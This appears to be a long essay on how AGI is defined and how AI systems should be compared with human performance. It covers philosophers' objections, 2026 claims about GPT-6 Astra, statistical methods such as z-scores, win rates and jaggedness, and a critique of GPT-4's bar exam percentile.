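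Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues use humans as the measure in their definition, but dismiss the objection that models have no body as bias in favour of humans. Story thinks a disembodied alien might well be intelligent and still not meet that definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving about is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Many definitions of AGI exclude physical work for similar reasons. But Chen's group would then need to explain why judging distances or finding a way through a building doesn't count as cognitive.

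*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, finds a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Showing that a model is intelligent in some general way doesn't show that it meets the definition of AGI, a technical term with its own history.

Critics also asked whether something can be generally intelligent if it never sets its own goals. Chen and colleagues compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when people came to ask. Such a system seems adequate for giving advice, since a tenant with a letter from her landlord wants accurate answers and doesn't need the assistant to have its own goals. But it wouldn't satisfy OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy.

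#### Whether behaviour is enough

Chen and colleagues say we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed in the Daily Nous discussion. A program that looked up its replies in an enormous table, with a good reply to every possible typed conversation, would pass any test through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and that its weight depends on what else we know. We know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a language model.

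The usual reply is that the table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant, because the table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. Size does matter as evidence, however, because a language model is far too small to store an answer to every question. When it answers a new one well, it must be doing something other than looking it up, though what it is doing remains an open question. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

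Maudlin's objection applies wherever the bar is set. If output alone can never show intelligence, then outperforming every human at everything would not be enough to qualify a model as AGI. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the best human to the typical one as the standard. It also matters little to the tenant, who needs a correct answer whether or not the assistant understands her question.

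#### The charge that AGI has been redefined

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that recent claims lower the original standard for AGI, which was flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They say claims like Chen and colleagues' replace this standard with high scores on known tests. Developers can train models on questions like those in the tests, and a chatbot called Eugene Goostman once "passed" a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges.

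They are right that early definitions, such as Goertzel and Pennachin's, emphasized solving new problems. But that definition didn't specify a human level, so the history supports requiring flexibility without settling whether an AI must be as flexible as a typical person or a brilliant one.

Their evidence varies in strength. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also cite studies from 2023 of how much of a typical job AI could do, but those studies covered much older systems. In a more relevant study from 2025, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm answers. An adviser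 that agrees with sensible people on easy cases but doesn't recognize the doubtful ones could be dangerous. Newer models may do better.

### The calculator objection

Marcus had already attacked the typical-person bar in 2023, when Legg defended it. Legg wrote that if some people now wanted a bar most humans would fail, this showed how much progress AI had made. Marcus replied that he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at sums. He expects a calculator to be right every time. He thinks an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and know the difference.

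This is too strict as a test of intelligence. No human is perfectly reliable, and an accountant who sometimes makes mistakes in arithmetic is still generally intelligent. Marcus also listed things that ordinary people can do but the systems of 2023 couldn't, such as coping with unusual situations on the road, summarizing a new film, and learning a game from its rules. The list suggests that the systems fell short of Legg's bar, but it gives no reason to raise it. Two years later Marcus co-signed *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult. He seems to object less to ordinary humans as a standard than to systems that are unreliable or can do only some of what ordinary humans do.

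The objection is stronger for advice. A solicitor who hasn't read the new Act will usually admit it and look it up. If an assistant is right more often than a typical person but sounds just as sure when it is wrong, a tenant can't tell which of its answers to check. A popular assistant can also repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks the same question, while a mistaken friend misleads only one tenant. An assistant could therefore be more accurate on average than 90% of people and still do more harm than many of them, which its percentile doesn't measure.

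### Learning something new

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks of AGI as the ability to figure out how to do things you don't yet know how to do, as distinct from already knowing how to do many things. On this view, the fact that chat assistants give better answers than the typical person is the wrong kind of evidence for AGI. An assistant may explain eviction notices well because its training text contained thousands of explanations of them. A tenant who had never seen one, and spent a weekend working through the official guidance, would show an ability to figure out something new that the assistant's better answer doesn't.

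The distinction is less clear in practice. No training text contains this tenant's exact dates, arrears and broken boiler, so a good answer about her case requires some reasoning about a new problem. Lasting learning, the kind a new employee does over months, is harder to see in a chat, and Legg also found it lacking in the systems of late 2025.

Defining AGI as learning also does not avoid the question of which human to use, because an AI's speed of learning must still be compared with somebody's. The LessWrong essay agrees with Byrnes that solving new problems is central, but objects that Byrnes requires it at the level of a genius. The same choice arises in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels when it could keep its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's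 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A comparison with the fastest testers might look quite different. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not regard the result as proof of AGI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, goes further and argues that humans are not general intelligences because there are tasks no human can do. On this view, "human-level" and "general" mean different things. If he is right, pointing to ordinary people can't show what general intelligence requires, and the fourth step of the argument loses its support.

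Chen and colleagues called this position coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI, according to a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quoted on Daily Nous. Easwaran was not convinced that Alan Turing, whom they claim as an ally, would have done the same. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but it isn't clear that he would have applied the idea to intelligence.

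The best answer to Yampolskiy is probably to give up the term "AGI". Almost everyone who forecasts AGI is asking when machines will match some group of humans. They could ask the same question about "human-level AI", but they would still need to choose which humans.

### The best human available

Mollick has suggested that people deciding whether to use AI compare it with the best human they could actually get help from at that time and place. Suppose the tenant opens her letter on a Sunday night. The nearest free legal clinic has no appointments for three weeks, and the most knowledgeable person she can phone is a cousin who once had a dispute over a deposit. By this standard, the assistant only needs to be more helpful than the cousin, but if the tenant's sister were a housing lawyer, she would do better to phone her sister.

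This differs from the tiers of AI that Mollick proposed in *Superhuman?*, a 2024 post on One Useful Thing. One tier, "Artificial Focused Intelligence", covers systems that beat the average expert at a particular demanding task. He wrote that you would rather consult such a system than a random expert, though the best humans would still do better. He thought AI had probably reached this level in parts of medicine, law and consulting. But the tenant can't consult a random expert on Sunday night, so an AI could fall well short of this tier and still be her best option.

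The comparison is hard to fault as a guide to action, provided it includes the option of doing nothing. Even when nobody is available to help, the assistant can leave the tenant worse off than no help would, for example by wrongly telling her to leave at once. She should also consider waiting three weeks for the clinic if the deadline in her letter allows it.

However, it can't define AGI, because the same program would be AGI to the tenant with the cousin but not to the tenant with the sister, and it would stop being AGI for the first tenant if the clinic hired more lawyers. The comparison also sets a low bar where people have been left without help. A government could use it to defend replacing legal aid with a chatbot that only has to beat whatever help remains.

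### Whether any threshold matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the dispute is about a line with no practical significance. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and affected the war at once. They argue that no particular level of AI ability makes a visible difference, and that even very capable systems take decades to change an economy, as electricity did, because firms must build products, train staff and reorganize their work.

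They also identify a problem with any definition of AGI. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and the same system can have large or small effects depending on how people use it. Anyone who wants the term to mark a transformation would therefore have to wait to see whether one happened.

One of their examples shows how hard performance can be to define. Language models are at best mediocre at chess, but a model that can use a computer could download a chess program and beat any human with it. Whether the model counts as superhuman at chess depends on whether the definition allows tools.

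A threshold can still matter if people attach consequences to it. OpenAI applied special restrictions to Astra because it judged that the model had crossed a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. But that threshold is tied to one ability and a reason for caution. A general label such as AGI includes neither, so the example doesn't support an AGI threshold.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is more concerned about the consequences of the label, since a declaration of AGI could affect company valuations, contracts and regulation. He proposes a procedure for judging definitions before anyone relies on them. It asks five questions:

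- Can independent judges agree on whether a system has passed?
- Does the definition require breadth, using a range of tasks fixed in advance?
- Is it explicit about whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the comparison, or in his words "which human, at what"?
- Does the rule stay the same over time, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results?

He rates each answer low, partial or high, and deliberately doesn't add up the ratings. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a positive verdict, who certifies it, and who can appeal or revise it. Definitions that count better-than-human performance on some set of tasks rate low on breadth, autonomy and the comparison, mostly because the person making the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans.

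Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim is very close to the argument from chat assistants. The answer depended on what counts under each kind of AGI definition.

| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | "Better than people at many tasks" | Yes |
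| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's charter | Undetermined without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Place on a scale of ability and breadth | Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | No |
| Nothing, because the term is unfit for a yes-or-no verdict | Sceptics of the term | No verdict |

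The single "yes" was almost guaranteed, because the claim is itself about performance on a set of tasks. One person also chose the definitions, rated them and ran the test, and he says others need to repeat it. His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and the "no" for learning new skills is the most out of date, because it relied on a 2025 contest in which the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles. The procedure is still useful for showing what a claim leaves out.

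### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. His post also mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 coming next (Tribune, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*).

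Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Business Standard, which notes that the launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, instead uses the definition in OpenAI's charter. Neither definition specifies which humans the systems must surpass.

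Both companies had also played down the term. Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Huang had recently suggested that it was effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*, which described his post as partly an advertisement for chips. He had already declared AGI achieved in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. If AGI arrived in March, Astra can't have been its arrival unless he changed the bar in between. Commercial interest doesn't make either man wrong, but Aguilera Briones's audit would record that the people who issued the verdict profit from it.

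The published standards don't point to Astra's release as the moment AGI arrived either. Chen and colleagues would date AGI to earlier models, and Legg thought the announcement premature. Brockman's best defence is that he was predicting that people would look back in a couple of years and place the creation of AGI around Astra's release, perhaps with Astra itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also think only hindsight could settle the matter, but they would wait to see the effects on the world.

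Mollick was more specific in November 2026, when he tried Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, before its public launch. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out most actual jobs. He judged that the model "almost" met it, falling short because it was still well behind people in parts of many tasks.

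Mollick tested the AI's range with unusual requests. From a single prompt, it turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console with six games. He also asked it to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that uses the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. The results are impressive, but no human experts attempted the same tasks, so the comparison with "most experts" is Mollick's own estimate.

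Later that month the dispute moved on to superintelligence. After an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots could not match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. Musk did not name a model or explain his standard, but he was responding to a proof that had eluded the best mathematicians for more than 160 years. LeCun compared AI with teenagers and children on physical tasks that most definitions of AGI leave out.

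## How percentiles behave across many tasks

Musk and LeCun disagreed about superintelligence partly because one was thinking of a mathematical proof and the other of driving. Anyone who calls an AI "better than 90% of people" has to combine its rankings on many such tasks into one ranking, and several reasonable methods give different answers.

### Putting tasks on one scale

Raw marks are hard to combine, because 13 out of 15 in mathematics and 41% on visual puzzles are on different scales. The usual remedy is the z-score, which expresses the gap between a score and the human average in units of how much people differ:

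z = (x − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

Here x is the system's score, and the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their mean. If those scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, each z-score corresponds to a percentile. A z-score of −1 is the 16th percentile, 0 is the 50th, 1 is the 84th, 1.28 is the 90th and 2 is the 98th.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris et al., 2026) calculates z-scores for two Google models on the AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for American school students who did well in an earlier contest. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples.

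| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore in roughly the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. Both models are old now, and the example was meant only to show the method.

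The method has two weaknesses. First, it compares the mathematics score with those of strong students, whom the paper treats as experts, but the puzzle score with those of people in general. Against all adults, the mathematics z-score would surely be much higher. Second, the tests have ceilings. A perfect score on the puzzles gives z = (100 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8 = 1.57, which is about the 94th percentile. The formula therefore implies that 6% of people would beat a system that got every puzzle right, which is impossible. Counting the people who scored lower avoids this error, but it requires each person's score, not just the mean and the spread.

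A single extreme score can also dominate an average. A calculator's z-score for long multiplication, for example, would be so high that it would outweigh all its other scores. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest clipping z-scores at a limit such as 3, so that anything higher counts as 3 and anything lower than −3 counts as −3.

Current models can also produce scores that need clipping at the bottom. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 questions about pictures, such as how many loops a tangle contains. GPT-5.5 did best with 10.6%, while three human testers scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a z-score of about −48, which means very little because three people are too few to show how widely people in general differ. They are also too few to support a percentile, since a model can only beat none, one, two or all of them. The gap is clearly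 large, although newer models may have narrowed it.

A high z-score can also mean only a modest practical advantage. Gwern cites the 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*, which estimates that among about 1,000 healthy people, the best does only three times as well as the worst on absolute measures such as running speed. Gwern tentatively suggests that someone who can do 1.5 times as much as the median person might be at the 99.9th percentile. Knowledge probably varies more. Some adults know nothing about eviction law, so the same percentile there could mean a much larger advantage.

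### One profile, several verdicts

Suppose researchers test an assistant on five tasks and compare it with all adults. The scores are invented.

| Task | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a landlord's letter | 3 | 99.9th |
| Drafting a reply to it | 3 | 99.9th |
| Checking a café's accounts | 2 | 98th |
| Judging how urgent a child's fever is | 1 | 84th |
| Judging which of two cars in a photograph is larger | −1 | 16th |

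The average z-score is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1.6, which is about the 95th percentile on the scale of a single task. The assistant beats the median adult on four tasks and reaches the top decile on three. Whether it passes a bar depends on the rule for combining the tasks:

| Rule | Typical-person bar | Top-decile bar |
|---|---|---|
| The average z-score must reach the bar | Pass | Pass |
| More than half the tasks must reach it | Pass | Pass |
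| At least 80% of the tasks must reach it | Pass | Fail |
| Every task must reach it | Fail | Fail |

People who define AGI have used several of these rules. The Forecasting Research Institute requires 90% of the tasks in each occupation. According to AGI Society, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The Levels of AGI scale requires "most" tasks. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues say that a system's floor, the general level its weaker abilities reach, determines its level of AGI. If the photograph task sets the floor, the invented assistant is at the lowest level at best, despite its excellent legal letters.

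The percentile for an average z-score depends on how closely the abilities are related. On one task, a z-score of 1.6 is higher than about 95% of people's scores. But people's averages over five tasks are closer together than their scores on any one task, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. If the five abilities were unrelated, the standard deviation of those averages would be 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. An assistant with an average z-score of 1.6 would then be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one person in 6,000 would have a higher average. The 95th percentile would be right only if people who were good at one task were always equally good at the others.

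#### The jaggedness index

The assistant has a jagged profile. Morris and colleagues measure this with a jaggedness index, J, which is the standard deviation of the system's own z-scores after clipping:

J = √(sum of (z − average z)² ÷ number of tasks)

For the invented assistant, the differences from 1.6 are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −2.6. Their squares add up to 11.2, so J = √(11.2 ÷ 5), or about 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a J of 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.91. The Gemini figures cover only two tasks, so J is half the gap between the two z-scores. The drop therefore shows that Gemini's puzzle score improved faster than its mathematics score, but not that its abilities became more even in general.

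J doesn't measure how good a system is. An assistant at the 16th percentile on everything would have a J of 0. J can also rise when a system improves. If the invented assistant became as good at judging fevers as it is at explaining letters, and got no worse at anything else, its J would rise slightly, to 1.55.

The baseline also makes humans look more even than they are. J is zero for a system that matches the average on every task, but almost no individual does that. If people's abilities at mathematics and visual puzzles were unrelated, about one person in five would have a gap between the two abilities as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 30 would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A fair comparison would be between a system's J and the J of individual people.

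### How few people would pass

A bar that applies to every task is much harder to meet than the same bar on one task. Half of all people beat the median at any one task. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that someone beats the median at all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance of being in the top decile at all ten would be (1/10)¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, so among the roughly 8 billion people alive, we would expect fewer than one to qualify.

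However, abilities are related. A correlation of 0 means that someone's rank at one task doesn't help predict their rank at another, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone has the same rank at both. The middle rows below assume normal curves and the same correlation between every pair of tasks.

| Correlation between abilities | Beat the median on all ten | In the top decile on all ten |
|---|---|---|
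| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 600 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Correlations between different kinds of test are often around 0.3 to 0.5, though they vary with the tests and the people taking them. With correlations in that range, somewhere between 1 in 27 and 1 in 11 people would beat the median on every one of ten varied mental tests.

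Good data on many tasks at once is scarce. *CogBattery* (2026) scored 54 language models on 13 psychological tasks, such as recalling strings of digits, to compare how scores correlate across tasks in models and in people. But no group of people in its data had done all 13. Professional skills may be less closely correlated than scores on mental tests, because a solicitor and a nurse have spent years training in different things.

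The chance of beating the median on every task falls as the list gets longer, from 1 in 1,024 for ten unrelated tasks to about 1 in a million for twenty. Morris and colleagues note that lists of cognitive abilities usually have 10 to 20 main categories, but that one American database has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Splitting one broad task into several narrow ones can therefore make an "every task" rule stricter without any change in what people or machines can do. Allowing a few failures makes the rule much easier to meet: about 1 person in 18 would beat the median on at least eight of ten unrelated tasks.

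So the typical person would usually fail a test that required typical performance at everything. The LessWrong essay's objection to definitions that exclude most humans therefore applies even to a median bar, if it allows no exceptions. Legg's minimal AGI avoids part of this problem because it requires only what people can typically do. If nine in ten people can do each of ten unrelated tasks, about 35% can do all ten, which is far more than 1 in 1,024 but still a minority.

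A demanding rule could still be right for a machine. An employer can give each person the work they are good at, but a company that wants one system to do everything needs that system to have no serious weakness.

### The best person at every task

The best human score has no fixed percentile because it depends on how many people take part, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 100 people will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. On a test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, those are marks of 75, 82 and 99. The normal curve must eventually stop fitting, since it would put the best of a billion people above the maximum mark of 100. A claim that an AI is "better than every human" therefore means little unless researchers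 say how many people they tested and how they found them.

When applied to many tasks, the bar also combines the scores of different people. If 1,000 people took ten unrelated tasks, the top scorers on each task would average a z-score of about 3.2, while the best all-rounder would average only about 1.0 across all ten. Even if the correlation between tasks were 0.5, the best all-rounder would average about 2.4. A system could therefore have a higher average than anyone in the group and still score below the top person on every task.

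Like people, models differ in what they are good at. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the six models tended to get different questions right, so picking the best model for each question would give a higher score than any one model achieved.

### From win rates to percentiles

Many studies report how often judges prefer an AI's answer to a person's answer to the same request, rather than a percentile. This win rate can differ from the AI's percentile, since an AI that wins 77% of the time may be better than 90% of people.

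The reason is that luck affects each pairing. Suppose a system's typical answer has a z-score of 1.28, the 90th percentile. The person it faces may be strong or weak, that person may write an unusually good or bad answer, and the system's own answer may be better or worse than usual. If each of these three sources of variation has a standard deviation of 1, their variances add up to 3. The gap in quality between the two answers then averages 1.28, with a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73. The system wins whenever the gap is above zero:

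win rate = Φ(1.28 ÷ √3) = Φ(0.74) = 77%

Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. More generally, if s is the ratio of how much one author's answers vary to how much people differ, the formula is:

win rate = Φ(z ÷ √(1 + 2s²))

The same win rate can therefore mean quite different percentiles:

| Win rate | Answers do not vary (s = 0) | Answers vary as much as people differ (s = 1) | Answers vary twice as much (s = 2) |
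|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60th | 67th | 78th |
| 70% | 70th | 82nd | 94th |
| 77% | 77th | 90th | 99th |
| 90% | 90th | 99th | Above 99.9th |

Researchers need several answers from each author to know which column applies. With only one, they can't tell whether a bad answer came from a weak author or a good author on a bad day. Judges who sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake also push the win rate towards 50%, which makes the stronger side look weaker than it is.

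The conversion from win rate to percentile works for one kind of task at a time. A system that wins 77% of pairings overall might be at the 90th percentile on every task, or it might win every pairing on 77% of tasks and lose every pairing on the rest. The percentile is also relative to the people who wrote the competing answers.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind framework they published in March 2026, divide cognition into ten faculties and rank a system on each instead of giving it a single overall percentile. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

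The evaluation has three stages.

1. **Test the system.** Researchers give it a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body should check them. They should include things people find easy as well as things people find hard.
2. **Test people.** A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools.
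3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, researchers calculate the share of the sample that the system beats.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median on at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. These descriptions apply the strict rule that every faculty counts. The middle profile would be hard for a person to achieve too, as the table of correlations shows.

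However, a score for a single faculty can still average strong results with weak ones. Perception covers sight, hearing and reading text, so an assistant that reads very well could score above the median while misjudging the cars in a photograph. Memory covers knowledge of law, medicine and finance as well as memory of events, so an assistant that knows a great deal of housing law might score well even if it forgot everything a tenant told it last week. The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine its task results directly, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions someone gets right, may work better.

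They also warn that any practical sample will probably miss some of what humans can do, so even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. Matching the best score in the sample would be a stronger test, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. In a sample of 1,000 adults, about ten people score above the 99th percentile, while the maximum depends on one person. If scores are normally distributed, the best z-score would typically shift by about 0.35 from one sample to the next, roughly three times as much as the 99th percentile.

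Other uncertainty comes from poorly written tasks, tasks that test something other than the intended faculty, and the randomness of the models, whose results can vary widely when they repeat a task. Tools can also change what a task tests. If an assistant can search the internet, a history quiz tests its searching rather than its memory, and a fair comparison would let people search too.

#### What has followed

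The framework included no results for any real system because good tests did not exist for much of it. Google DeepMind worked with the data science site Kaggle to offer $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

*Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, reports that a test called GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes. GAUGE checks whether a model can detect its own uncertainty and then declines to answer. This is close to what Marcus wanted from an AGI when he compared it to a calculator. GAUGE's creators tested eight leading models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize in another track, executive functions,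 with a partner.

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests the reliability of language models (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, and the company is offering $50,000 for tasks that the leading models still fail. This standard is demanding because a model that is right 95% of the time on each attempt will get ten attempts in a row right only about 60% of the time.

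The framework could use tests from these projects, but no full profile of a real system on all ten faculties seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Nobody can yet say whether any current system is above the median adult on all ten by DeepMind's own criteria.

### Whether "human level" refers to anything

Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that better measurement would leave a more basic problem, because "human-level intelligence" has no fixed reference point. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed allowance of time or equipment. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison that can't serve as a theoretical definition.

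He adds that even a fixed human baseline would not define generality. People are good at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for, such as understanding what a speaker means, and bad at some tasks that are easy for machines, such as adding very large numbers. Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that some tasks are beyond every human.

Majumdar would require any claim about AGI to specify the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and the resources the system may use. Without these, he considers the claim undefined and so neither true nor false. His scheme includes two summaries of performance: the average, weighted by how often each task comes up, and the level the system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. For the invented assistant with five equally common tasks, the average is 1.6. The second measure is 1 if it excludes the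 worst fifth of tasks and −1 if it excludes none.

The assistant's result depends on how often each task comes up. If half of all requests were about photographs and the other four tasks shared the rest equally, its average z-score would fall from 1.6 to about 0.6, or from the 95th percentile to the 73rd. With equally common tasks, the assistant beats the median on exactly 80% of requests, so under a rule that requires 80%, even a slight increase in requests about photographs would make it fail. Majumdar argues more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict that a system is AGI.

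His objection is strongest against slogans and weaker against Burnell and colleagues, who specify the people, the faculties and the conditions, though they leave open how to weight the tasks within a faculty. And people often want a sociological comparison. The tenant does not need a theory of general intelligence to choose between asking an assistant and asking her cousin. It would help her to know, for example, whether the assistant answers at least nine in ten of the questions that tenants in England actually ask more accurately than 90% of adults without legal training who have an hour and a search engine.

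## Exams and question sets scored against people

The easiest way to learn whether an assistant knows more than nine in ten untrained adults is to give both the same questions and mark the answers against a key. For example, the law sets how many weeks' notice a landlord must give a tenant who owes three months' rent, so a question about it has one right answer. Because no judge has to compare replies, researchers can test thousands of people and dozens of models.

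These tests measure knowledge and reasoning on closed questions, with answers set in advance. They leave out much of what an adviser does. The examiner has already picked out the relevant facts, phrased the problem clearly and often listed four possible answers. A tenant seeking advice has only a worrying letter and may not realize that the letter's date matters. A high score shows that an assistant has knowledge that good advice needs, but not that it would ask her for the date if she left it out.

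Professional exams already have human scores to compare against, because thousands of people have taken them. But those people are not typical adults, and they differ from one another.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work.

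Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace that figure in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. OpenAI's technical report gave no source for it, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The closest match he found was a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 but ranked it against different test takers.

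| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, mostly repeating the exam | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| July takers | About 68th | 86th | About 48th |
| First-time takers (estimated) | 62nd | About 79th | About 42nd |
| Those who passed (estimated) | 45th or 48th | About 69th | About 15th |

For the estimated rows, he assumed that first-time takers' scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 287.6, and he used the most common pass mark, 270. His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but his results section puts it at the 45th. The lower figure fits these assumptions better. If GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers, the standard deviation must be about 34, which puts about 30% of them below 270. Out of every 100 first-time takers, GPT-4 beat 62, of whom 30 failed.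 That leaves 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%.

The researchers who ran the original test rejected the 68th-percentile reading, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who pass if the percentile is meant to show how it compares with actual lawyers. That seems right. OpenAI didn't say which group it had used, and it described its percentile estimates as conservative even though this one was based on the weakest group available.

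The written half of the bar exam matters more to someone who wants advice, because a reply to a landlord is closer to an essay than to a multiple-choice question. On that half, GPT-4 beat only about 15% of the people who passed the exam. Even that figure is uncertain, because Martínez found problems with how the original team graded the essays.

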